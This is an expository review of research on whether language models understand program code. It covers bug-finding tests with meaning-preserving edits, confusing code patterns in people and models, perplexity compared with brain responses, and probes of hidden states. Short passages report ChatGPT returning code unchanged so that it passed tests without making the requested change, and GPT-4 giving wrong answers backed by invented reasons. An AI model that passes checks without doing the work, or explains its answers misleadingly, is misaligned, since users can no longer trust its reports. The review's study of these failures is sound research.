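Suppose a model is tested on 200 programs with one fault each. It finds each of the 100 hard faults on 10% of attempts and each of the 100 easier ones on 50%. On its first attempt, it should find 10 hard faults and 50 easier ones. If it sees those 60 programs again, unchanged, it should find 1 of the 10 and 25 of the 50, and miss the other 34, or 57%.

In general, if p is the chance of finding a given fault on one attempt and E stands for the average over all faults, the expected failure rate on a retest of the faults already found is

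1 − E[p²] / E[p].

If the answers are perfectly repeatable, every p is 0 or 1 and the rate is zero. If all faults are equally hard, the rate equals the original failure rate, 1 − E[p], which would be 74% for the models in this study. The edits could therefore account for anywhere from 4 to 78 points of the 78% failure rate, assuming both averages cover a similar mix of models and faults. In the 57% example, they would account for 21 points.

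Haroon and colleagues don't report repeated trials, a retest of unedited programs, or the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Their results therefore can't be used to narrow this range.

Other work suggests that repeatability varies widely. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), models gave unstable answers even with the same prompt and temperature, especially on complex project code without a bug report. By contrast, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that rerunning a tool-calling test unchanged altered the result on only 0.7% to 2.7% of items.

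Fixing the temperature at zero wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because a model might give the same answer every time to one exact prompt but a different answer after any small, irrelevant change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was changed, but it also changed 14.1% when a sentence was only paraphrased, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. An edit can explain changed answers only to the extent that it changes more of them than a harmless edit of similar size.

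Models also tend to answer less consistently on tasks where they score low. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models questions from six datasets under 24 conditions, such as rewording and added noise. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently it answered. They didn't test code, but their result suggests that a model that finds a quarter of the faults will give unstable answers however the code is edited.

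Even so, some of Haroon and colleagues' results show that the edits made the models worse at finding the faults again. In Python, the models found 43.0% of the faults again after one application of an edit and 27.6% after eight. In Java, the figures were 14.8% and 6.7%. Chance alone wouldn't make accuracy fall as the number of applications rises.

Chance also can't explain how low the Java scores are. Faults that a model has already found should be at least as easy for it as the average fault, so its accuracy in a retest on the unedited code should at least match its original accuracy. That original accuracy averages about 21% over all models and fault types in Java, well above 14.8%. The edits could still lower accuracy for some reason other than a failure to follow the program.

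### Line numbers and comments

The prompt in Haroon and colleagues' paper ends with the program and doesn't mention line numbers. If the models received the code without line numbers, they had to count lines to answer, which is hard in a 250-line file and has nothing to do with understanding the fault. One model, QwQ 32B, sometimes gave a line number beyond the end of the program. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but miscounting is a simpler explanation.

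Miscounting could also explain part of the ranking of edits. Renaming doesn't change the number of lines, while dead code adds lines and pushes the fault further down. The script updates the correct line number after each edit, but the model has more lines to count.

Misleading comments raise a different difficulty because they change the evidence about what a program should do without changing its behaviour. A fault is a mismatch between code and intention, and programmers normally state their intentions in comments and names. One program in the study draws a grid for a game, and its planted fault makes a loop stop one row early. According to the added comment, the grid fills itself with "unique, random values for each cell". If the code doesn't do that, a reader who trusts the comment has found another mismatch. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't tell the model to trust the description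 over the comments.

A model misled by a comment may have followed the code correctly but misjudged its purpose. This is less of an excuse when the prompt contains a clear specification, because a careful reader would check the comment against it. Being misled by dead code is better evidence that a model failed to follow the code, because a reader who can tell that a block never runs has no reason to blame it for a wrong result.

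### Faults near the top of the file

In the revised version, 56% of the faults the models found were in the first quarter of the file. In the first version, half were in the first quarter and 18% in the last. Haroon and colleagues infer that models understand earlier code better. The same pattern could arise if models miscount lines more often further down the file, or if they tend to name early lines.

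In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided the counting problem by asking for a method (a named function) instead of a line. For each of 501 Java faults from real projects, they gave GPT-4o mini a failing test, its error trace and a list of the methods the test had run, and asked it to rank those most likely to contain the fault. The model ranked the faulty method first in 57.4% of cases when it was at the top of the list, but in only 19.4% when the list was reversed. Three runs at temperature zero gave nearly identical results, so random variation can't explain the gap.

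Even in the shortest quarter of prompts, which averaged six methods, accuracy fell from 79% to 44%. Renaming the methods didn't remove the gap either, so the model probably wasn't recalling known bugs.

The score was about 21% when the methods were listed in random order, almost as low as when the faulty method came last. If understanding faded gradually along the list, the score for a random order should be about halfway between the scores with the faulty method first and last. The results look more like a preference for whichever method comes first, which is scored as correct when that method happens to be faulty.

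Rafi and colleagues also gave the model the methods in groups of ten, carrying the earlier rankings forward. The two orders then scored 43.3% and 42.1%, compared with 55.5% and 33.9% for groups of fifty. The smaller groups raised the low score and lowered the high one, as expected if part of the high score came from a preference for early methods.

A tester can separate a tendency to pick early lines from poor understanding by recording where the wrong answers fall. If a model also places the bug in the first quarter of the file when it is elsewhere, its correct answers for bugs in that quarter overstate how well it understands the code. In output prediction, results are weakest near the middle of long prompts, so one explanation may not fit both tasks.

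### Nearly all faults found, edits or not

The nine models in the first version of Haroon and colleagues' study all date from March 2025 or earlier. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) tested three much newer models in October 2026, OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 single-line faults in 144 short Python solutions to LeetCode programming problems. For each edited program, they ran tests to check that the edits left the correct version working, that the faulty version still failed at the same point, and that undoing the fault repaired it.

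The model received a problem description and the program with numbered lines. It had to name the faulty line without running the program, and it had two attempts at each program. Daxerer and colleagues included every fault in their comparison, whether or not the model had found it before the edits.

| Model | Faults found, original programs | Faults found, edited programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
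| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Replacing variable names with single letters made almost no difference. Adding dead code, distracting comments and conditions that are always true also had almost no effect, even though together these edits typically made the programs five times as long. Rewriting `for` loops in a more roundabout form and wrapping conditions in double negatives did make a difference. The worst combination lowered Luna 6's score by 3.8 points.

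In the two most harmful sets of edits, Luna 6 gave 91 wrong answers on faults it had found both times in the original program, or about 4% of its attempts at such faults. It missed only 1.8% of faults without edits, so chance probably doesn't explain all of these errors, but the effect is tiny compared with the 78% figure, which is a rough equivalent.

In 71% of Luna 6's new errors and 68% of Qwen 3.8's, the model blamed a condition with a double negative, although such conditions made up less than a tenth of the lines. These errors show that the models relied to some extent on how the code looked, because working out the condition's value would have shown that the double negative was harmless. Double negatives were still a reasonable place to look for tampering, since the prompt had said that the program contained one injected bug, and some of the real bugs did add or remove a "not".

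The marking method affected the results more than the edits did. Some edits split a statement over several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any line of the faulty statement. When they accepted only the line with the planted change, the edits lowered Luna 6's score by 8.8 points instead of 1.5. They then checked the explanations for 135 answers that only the lenient marking had accepted, and 133 described the real fault. Haroon and colleagues' edits didn't split statements, but the result shows how misleading it can be to judge what a model has found by line number.

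The studies differ in program length as well as in the age of their models. Half of the faulty programs had no more than about 13 lines before editing, so even the lengthened versions were usually far shorter than Haroon and colleagues' 250 lines. The LeetCode problems were public before July 2024, so a model may find a fault by comparing the program with a solution it remembers. Editing the program's text doesn't prevent this, because the problem description stays the same. The results show that the fragility Haroon and colleagues reported isn't a general feature of language models, but they don't show how the newer models find the faults.

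Models still struggle with larger and less familiar code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs, and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. No model found more than 20.8% of these bugs. However, a panel of models checked a sample of the findings that matched none of the fixes, and confirmed 84% as real bugs. A model's failure to name a particular bug in real code is therefore poor evidence that it has misunderstood the code, especially if nobody has checked the rest of the program for other bugs.

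### Controls for a stronger test

To test whether understanding survives an edit, researchers also need to retest the same programs without the edit. The difference between the two failure rates measures how much harm the edit did. Daxerer and colleagues recorded two attempts at each original program, which allows this comparison. Scores on those attempts were high, so few failures after an edit would be due to chance anyway.

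The test also needs a harmless edit of the same length. For a misleading comment, this could be an accurate comment with as many tokens in the same place. For dead code, it could be neutral text that moves the fault equally far down the file. Without this control, a tester can't tell whether a model mistook dead code for live code or just did worse on a longer program. Length seems to matter in industrial code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined warnings from bug-detection software at Tencent, and the functions in cases that every method got wrong were on average 95.6 lines longer than the rest of the dataset would suggest. Longer functions may also be harder for other reasons, so the comparison should use the same program at two lengths.

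By asking the model to explain the fault, a tester can avoid crediting a lucky guess at the line number or rejecting a correct diagnosis that is one line off. The tester can also ask for a repair and run the tests on it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in *SEMLOC* with 809 real Python bugs. When the tests confirmed a repair at the line their system ranked first, that line was correct 93.6% of the time. The models' own confidence was less reliable. When asked directly for the faulty line, they reported at least 90% confidence in about three quarters of their answers, and 84.1% of those answers were correct.

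The *SEMLOC* results also show how much a missing specification can lower scores. Four models ranked the faulty line first in 50.0% of cases when they saw only the function, and in 82.0% when they also saw passing and failing tests. One function adds a number where it should subtract it, but it fails only when large inputs exceed the range of numbers the computer can represent, so a reader who sees only the code has to imagine such an input.

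Asking the model for a failing input would test this directly. With the minus sign in line 6 of `f`, the input `[3, 4, 6]` exposes the fault, but `[3, 5]` doesn't because it contains no even number. The model must also identify the caller's list as the place where the fault appears, since the return value is correct either way. A script can then run the faulty and correct versions on the input and compare the results, so a model that flags the minus sign gets no credit if its input doesn't expose the fault.

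Several studies from 2026 use failing inputs. Paina and colleagues told their judges to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), models have to produce inputs that crash real software, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 60 of 77 challenges. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) gives credit for inputs that expose incorrect programs, but the model writes these inputs from the problem description without seeing the programs, so it can succeed by anticipating common mistakes. None of these studies requires a failing input both before and after a meaning-preserving edit.

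## Whether the code that confuses people also confuses models

Models often do worse after someone renames variables or rewrites a loop, but such changes also confuse people, including experts. Several of the studies above treat the models' worse results as a sign that they don't understand the code, but those results need to be compared with people's results on the same changes.

Soloway and Ehrlich argued in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) that expert programmers rely on two kinds of knowledge: plans, such as the running total in `f`, and conventions for turning plans into programs, which they called rules of discourse. One such rule is that a variable's name should match its job. Renaming `total` to `count` would break this rule without changing what `f` does, but a reader who trusted the name would expect line 6 to add 1 instead of `x`.

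Experts understood conventional programs much better than beginners did, but they lost much of this advantage on programs that broke the conventions. They presumably still knew what a loop or an assignment does, but experts usually rely on conventions instead of checking each line. In these programs that habit misled them, much as misleading names misled models in the bug-finding tests.

### Small patterns that people misread

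In 2017 Dan Gopstein and colleagues searched for the smallest pieces of C code that people misread, which they called atoms of confusion. Each atom has only one meaning to the computer and can be replaced by plainer code that does the same thing. Seventy-three people each worked out by hand what 84 tiny programs would print. For 15 of the 19 patterns the researchers suspected of being confusing, people made reliably more errors on the version with the pattern than on the plainer one.

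| Pattern | Confusing version | Plainer version | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-increment | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;` | `V1` gets the old value of `V2` |
| Literal encoding | `printf("%d", 013);` | `printf("%d", 11);` | A leading zero means base 8, so `013` is 1 × 8 + 3 |
| Omitted braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | `if (V) { F(); } G();` | `G` runs whether or not `V` is true |
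| Comma operator | `V3 = (V1 += 1, V1);` | `V1 += 1; V3 = V1;` | The whole expression takes the value of its last part |

These patterns are common in real software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found more than 3.6 million of them in 14 large C and C++ projects, or about one every 23 lines.

The 2017 experiment recorded only whether each answer was right. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked 14 programmers to talk through eight of the tiny programs each, to find out why people went wrong. The nine professionals got 3 of their 72 programs wrong, and the five students got 14 of their 40 wrong. All the errors were on programs designed to confuse.

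Something other than the suspected pattern at least partly caused 7 of the 17 wrong answers. One program tested whether people know that C evaluates "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`), using the condition `0 && 1 || 2`. Two students got it wrong, but neither had trouble with the order. One thought the number 2 couldn't count as true, and the other thought a condition had to mention a variable.

Some right answers came from wrong beliefs. One professional, who had helped write a C++ library, thought that `&&` and `||` had equal priority and that C evaluated them from left to right. This gives the right result for `0 && 1 || 2`, but for `2 || 1 && 0` it would give false, while C gives true.

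Gopstein and colleagues list another of this programmer's answers as correct for the wrong reason, which seems too harsh. He had to decide whether the body of `if (10 % 3)` would run. He knew that 3 doesn't divide 10 evenly, so the remainder wasn't zero and the condition was true. He couldn't say what the remainder was, but he didn't need to. This is sound reasoning from a rough description of a value, like tracking only the length of the list in `f`.

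A drop in a model's score after a change of wording therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a working semantic model. A tester would first have to compare it with how much people's scores drop on the same programs. The professionals' 3 errors in 72 suggest that people who know a programming language well can read most of these patterns correctly, so a model that failed on a third of them would be performing more like the students.

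### Surprise in models and in brains

Abdelsalam and colleagues made a direct comparison between people and a model, using a measure called perplexity. The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of one in 500 has a perplexity of 500. For a stretch of n tokens T, the average perplexity is

PPL(T) = (1 / Pr(T))^(1/n),

where Pr(T) is the probability of the whole stretch. Higher values mean that the text was harder to predict.

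Researchers calculated perplexity with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for code, on 72 pairs of short Java programs. One program in each pair contained an atom of confusion and the other a plainer equivalent. Perplexity was higher for the confusing versions, with an effect size of 0.25 for the average over a whole program and 0.45 for the most surprising token within the atom. By the usual convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. Several smaller models gave very similar results.

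The human data came from an earlier experiment by Annabelle Bergum and colleagues, *Unexpected but informative* (2024). Twenty-four programmers worked out the output of the same programs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). When they looked at an atom of confusion, the signal at the front of the head rose, peaking about 600 milliseconds later. Abdelsalam and colleagues compared the size of this response with the model's perplexity for the same code. For the confusing versions, the rank correlation was 0.47, so perplexity rank accounts for about 22% of the variation in brain-response rank. For the plainer versions, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

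Perplexity is less useful for finding confusing code when nobody has marked it in advance. In one of the published examples, the most surprising token in the atom had a perplexity of 555, but a token elsewhere in the program reached 2,661 in both versions. Names and types near the start of a program often have high perplexity because the model has little context yet. After filtering out these and some other kinds of code, the researchers' automatic method found 46 of the 72 atoms. It also flagged almost as many places in the plainer programs (112) as in the confusing ones (115). Some of the flagged places in the plainer programs may be hard to read, since a plainer version only has to be less confusing than its counterpart. But where the flagged places didn't overlap with the code the researchers had marked, the correlation with brain responses was too uncertain to rule out zero.

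Abdelsalam and colleagues conclude that models and people are "similarly confused about the code". Their measurements support only the narrower conclusion that both respond to the same unexpected pieces of text. The brain response they used also occurs when a sentence ends in an unexpected but sensible way. For example, someone reading that a pearl necklace was bought for a woman's birthday may have expected the sentence to end with "collection", but easily understands "birthday".

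A reader can misunderstand code without being surprised by it, or be surprised by it and still understand it. Line 2 of `f`, `ys = xs`, is ordinary Python. A reader who thinks it copies the list will pass over it without surprise and then get the answer wrong. A C programmer may be startled to see `013` and still read it correctly as 11. A model trained on human-written code should give low probabilities to patterns that people rarely write, whether or not it can work out what those patterns do.

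Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an experiment by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan in which programmers answered more slowly and less accurately when code with the same behaviour had higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the code. To test whether the model also makes more errors on such code, researchers would still need to ask it what each program in the 72 pairs outputs and compare its errors with its perplexity.

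### Good explanations and wrong values

In a small C++ study, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked models to predict what code would output. They took code from three widely used libraries and made pairs of samples that differed only in whether they contained a confusing pattern. They used the libraries' own tests to check that both versions behaved the same. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3) and GitHub Copilot (running Claude Haiku 4.5), and added Gemini Flash 3.5 for output prediction.

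The researchers took 20 samples per pattern and marked all the models' explanations correct except those for numbers in an unusual notation, where the score fell to 90%. On output prediction, the same notation cut ChatGPT's score from 5 out of 5 to 2 and Copilot's from 5 to 4. When braces were left out, each model got one fewer answer right. ChatGPT also fell from 4 to 2 on an old and cryptic C++ technique for choosing between versions of a function. No model did worse on operator priority, increments or the comma operator.

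Five samples per pattern is very few. If the notation made no difference, all three of ChatGPT's errors on those ten samples would be on the confusing versions about one time in twelve, and the study included nearly thirty such comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. The kind of error is better evidence than the number of errors. In both tasks, the models read base-8 numbers as decimal, as two students in the think-aloud study did with `013`.

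The C++ study found no fall in scores for operator priority, but this is only weak evidence that models differ from people. In *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, José da Costa and colleagues tracked beginners' eyes and found that a clearer version of such code cut the time beginners spent on the confusing part by 38.6% and the number of attempts at an answer by 28%. The C++ study didn't measure effort. A model might need a longer chain of written reasoning for the confusing version and still get the answer right, which wouldn't change its score out of five.

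van de Wetering and colleagues suggest that models can explain code by recognising familiar patterns, without working through its execution. The choice of libraries makes this more likely, since their code and documentation are public and a model may already know what a function is for. Pennington's programmers had the opposite profile, with most of their errors on questions about purpose.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to add one of the confusing patterns, a variable reused for a second purpose, to existing code without changing its behaviour. ChatGPT returned every sample unchanged, so it passed all the tests without adding the pattern.

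An earlier paper, *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024), found a similar gap between general descriptions and details. It borrowed a method teachers use to check whether students understand the code they hand in. GPT-3.5 wrote 60 programs for six beginners' exercises, and a tool generated 399 multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 answered 88%, though GPT-4 was answering questions about GPT-3.5's programs.

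GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could usually say what a program was for. They did worst when asked for the last line of a loop (40% and 72%, respectively) or the successive values of a variable (55% and 70%). Students in earlier studies had scored between 30% and 50% on questions that required tracing their own programs. The models did somewhat better on such questions, although the programs and the wording of the questions differed.

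Lehtinen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by the first mistake in the explanation. Some resembled students' mistakes, such as describing a step that the program doesn't take, but others did not. Both models often miscounted lines, and GPT-4's most common error was to give a wrong answer followed by an invented reason. In one case it gave line 6 as the end of a loop, listed line 7 as part of the loop, and then gave line 6 as the end again. The prompt had asked it to "answer and explain", in that order. These models are long out of date, but GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave an answer that its explanation contradicted.

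### Predicting where models fail

If the same features make code hard for both people and models, measures of how complex code is for people should predict where models fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) tried about 300 of these measures, including length and the number of branches and names. They showed models a Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. Each wrong output was one the same program had produced for a different input. They then trained a statistical predictor to guess from the measures which questions a model would get right.

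Mächtle and colleagues scored the predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The predictor scored 0.55 with all the measures and 0.63 with only the most useful ones, most of which related to program length. A second predictor, made by fine-tuning a small code model called UniXcoder on the raw program, input and output, scored 0.86. They conclude that models' successes and failures follow patterns that differ from human reasoning about code.

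The study includes no human answers, and its measures are simple and not very good stand-ins for human difficulty. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which complexity measures were only weakly related to people's performance. A score of 0.63 for models might therefore be no worse than the score for people.

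The second predictor also had an advantage unrelated to how hard the code was. Llama 3.3 70B accepted only about 51% of the right outputs but rejected about 96% of the wrong ones. (The study lists these figures under precision and recall, and they fit the model's reported accuracy of 74% only if the two are swapped.) Knowing whether an output was right was therefore enough to predict fairly well whether Llama would succeed, with a score of 0.79. UniXcoder could often determine whether an output was right, since it judged 81.5% of them correctly when the researchers trained it on the original task. The complexity measures gave almost no information about this.

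This bias can't explain everything, since the second predictor scored 0.88 on UniXcoder's own successes and failures, and UniXcoder's errors were split more evenly between right and wrong outputs. But the gap between 0.63 and 0.86 doesn't measure how far models' difficulties differ from people's, because that would require people's answers to the same questions.

### Similar errors and similar mechanisms

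Lehmen and colleagues gave two models the materials from nine published experiments on program comprehension and measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual answers. One model was Llama 3.1 70B. The other was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, none of them about programming.

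Centaur came closer than Llama to the human answers in seven of the nine experiments. Overall, it gave a typical human answer a probability of about 20%, compared with 16% for Llama, a small effect (effect size 0.17). More than half of the answers were ratings, such as how readable a piece of code was, rather than statements about what a program does.

Three of the experiments were about atoms of confusion. Centaur did better than Llama on one, no better on another and slightly worse on the third. In all three, Llama gained more than Centaur from seeing the code. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that misreading such patterns may involve mental processes that the psychology experiments didn't cover.

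They attribute Centaur's overall advantage mainly to better use of the code and the instructions, because the advantage shrank when they removed either one. But it fell only from 0.17 to 0.13 when neither model could see the code, so most of it must come from general habits of answering. Training on unrelated experiments can evidently make a model's answers more like people's without making it read programs more like people do.

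Matching people's answers is also a different goal from understanding programs. If most people misread the C constant `013` as 13, a model has to make the same mistake to match them, even if it can correctly work out that the value is 11.

Even among people, the same wrong answer can have different causes. Of the two students who read `013` as 13, one had never seen the notation and reasoned that the computer had no need to store a leading zero. The other knew that some languages give the zero a meaning, but he believed that Python ignores it and guessed that C did the same. When the researcher told him that the number was in base 8, he added 8 and 1 and answered 9. ChatGPT's misreading probably has yet another cause, because its training data must have included many explanations of the notation. Asking it what a leading zero means in C would help show whether it lacked the rule or failed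 to apply it.

A shared error can still rule out some explanations. A reader who correctly applied the rules of C at every step would not get 13. Shared errors also matter in practice, because a programmer who misreads a line the same way a model does is unlikely to catch the model's mistake when checking its work.

A set of questions designed to separate possible causes would be more informative than any single error. The professional who gave `&&` and `||` equal priority should be right about `0 && 1 || 2` and wrong about `2 || 1 && 0`. If a model succeeded and failed on the same expressions as he did, over many examples, we could reasonably say that both were following the same mistaken rule. They could still be applying it in very different ways, because the rule determines only the answers, not how a brain or a model produces them.

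Differences in errors need the same caution. For example, models may miscount lines more often than people because they receive a program as a string of tokens, while people see the separate lines on a screen.

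## Reading program state from a model's internal activations

A model can reach the right answer in more than one way, so researchers also examine its hidden states, or activations. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the program from these activations.

### How researchers train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states show if `total` is above 5 in the function `f`. The researcher runs `f` on thousands of lists and notes the true value of `total` at a chosen point. The model then reads the same code and lists, and the researcher saves its hidden state h at a token that corresponds to that point. Each saved vector gets a label y, which is 1 if `total` is above 5 and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe, multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into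 a probability:

Pr(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then scores the probe on examples left out of training.

Loops make it hard to choose which token to probe. The model reads line 6 of `f` once, but for `[3, 4, 6]` the line runs twice, leaving `total` at 4 and then at 10, so no token in the code corresponds to just one of those states. If the model writes out a trace, each state has its own place in the text, but a probe may then only detect a value that the model has just written.

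A good score shows that the property can be computed from the hidden states, but the probe, rather than the model, may be doing the computing. If the hidden states contained only a copy of the code and the list, a powerful enough probe could learn to add up the even numbers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Many researchers prefer linear probes like the one above because they can do little more than compute a weighted sum, but a model may encode something in a form that a linear probe can't read.

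### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A common check is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and see whether its score falls to chance. It nearly always does, however powerful the probe is, because shuffled labels have no connection with the hidden states, so nothing the probe learns from them can help on new examples. A score above chance would reveal a mistake, such as the same example appearing in both training and testing, but a score at chance doesn't show that the model, rather than the probe, computed the program state when the labels were real.

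Control tasks are a better test of the probe's own abilities. Hewitt and Liang designed them for probes that predict parts of speech. A probe might label "walk" a verb just because it has memorised the word, an example that *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses. In a control task, the researcher gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. The probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

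selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy.

Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The measure is based on the assumption that hidden states contain no information about the random labels, but a probe can learn a word's label from a hidden state that identifies the word.

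Neither check suits programs very well. Random labels for program states would break the link between commands and their effects, so they can't test the main rival explanation, that the hidden states record the program's text and the probe has learned to execute the program.

### A model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard designed an experiment to test that explanation. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They used an 8-by-8 grid and five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Obstacles block the robot from moving forward. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command in the text produces exactly one new state.

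The training text contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Each program followed five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into. The model learned only to predict the next token, and the text did not include the states in between. Jin and Rinard then gave the model five pairs of starting and final grids for each of 10,000 new tasks, and in 92.4% of cases it wrote a program that worked on all five.

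As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden states, averaged over the layers, and executed the commands to get the true program states. Their probes predicted which way the robot faced, where it was relative to its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. For the current state (the state after the command the model is about to write), a linear probe scored 63.2% and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%.

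The model could have memorised some states from the final grids in its training text. To guard against this, Jin and Rinard trained it only on programs with at least six commands, so no final grid showed the state after the first few commands of a program. A long program can still end in the same state as a short one if some of its commands cancel out. The two-layer probe got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time after one to five commands. Memorisation still seems to play some part, because the linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six.

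The two-layer probe's accuracy at predicting the robot's position fell from 93% after one command to 63% after eight. Jin and Rinard regard this as a sign that the model executes the program, since errors build up over a run. But position gets harder to predict in any case, because the robot has moved at most one square after one command and could be in many places after eight.

In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of working programs rose together, and one explained 82% to 90% of the variation in the other. These figures come from about nine snapshots of a single training run. Many things improve as a model trains, so this correlation is only weak evidence that the model writes better programs because it represents program states better.

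### Probes for altered commands

Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes were executing a list of commands by keeping the programs and the hidden states but changing what the commands meant. They ran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute the commands about equally well under either set of meanings.

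One alteration swapped left and right turns. The other changed all five commands. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward, and "move" turned it left. The table gives the scores for the current state.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

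Every probe did best with the real meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a record of the text.

The first alteration swaps left and right, so the robot follows a mirror image of its real path unless it meets an obstacle. A probe that can read the real state can therefore usually work out the swapped one. The gap should be small whether the model tracks the robot perfectly or its hidden states contain only a list, so we can't infer from a gap of 1.7 points that the model contributed only that much of the 82.3.

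Changing all five commands makes the robot harder to follow. Normally only two commands change its direction, but four do after the alteration, so a probe that executed a list of commands would have more turns to track. It should score lower with the altered meanings even if the model supplied only the list. Jin and Rinard suggest that some sets of programs are easier under one set of meanings than another. Subtracting one score from another therefore can't show how much of the 82.3% is due to the model and how much to the probe.

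The size of the gap also depends on which state the probe predicts. For the state two commands before the current one, the two-layer probe scored 85.4% with the real meanings and 83.1% with all five changed. So the hidden states must contain enough of the text for a strong probe to execute it under quite different rules. For the state two commands ahead, the gap was nearly 12 points. Some of that may come from the prompt, which includes the final grids. As a program nears its end, its real states start to resemble those grids, while the states under altered meanings don't.

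Jin and Rinard also ran a version without this help, replacing the final grids with empty ones and giving the model existing programs. For the state after the last command the model had read, the two-layer probe scored 82.5% with the real meanings, 82.4% with left and right swapped, and 77.7% with all five commands changed. This test is difficult for the model because its training included no such prompts.

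The remaining gap of 4.8 points could reflect the extra turns, but it also grew over the second half of training, closely tracking the model's success at writing programs. The programs in this version were the same at every snapshot, so a fixed difference in difficulty can't easily explain the growth. That growth is probably the study's best evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands really do.

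The evidence that the model anticipates later states is weaker. Jin and Rinard compared the probes with a baseline that predicts no change in the state.

| State predicted | Two-layer probe | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| One command ahead | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Two commands ahead | 77.3% | 75.6% |

Only the two-layer probe beat the baseline, and only when predicting the state two commands ahead. The baseline has the advantage of starting from the true current state, which the probe often gets wrong. The probe also has an advantage, because the model's input shows where the robot must end up.

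### Coding agents at work on real software

A 350-million-parameter model trained on robot commands may have little in common with one that repairs software. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used probes on two much larger open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. Both ran as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run tests in a series of steps. Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, with up to ten runs per task. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

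After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the task's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a previously passing test now failed (a regression). They labeled each token with the results from the latest edit and trained a linear probe for each property.

They report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Mächtle and colleagues also used for their predictors. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means every positive example scores higher than every negative one. The table shows the AUC at the best of the five layers they tried.

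| Property | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Passes the tests | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Regression | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

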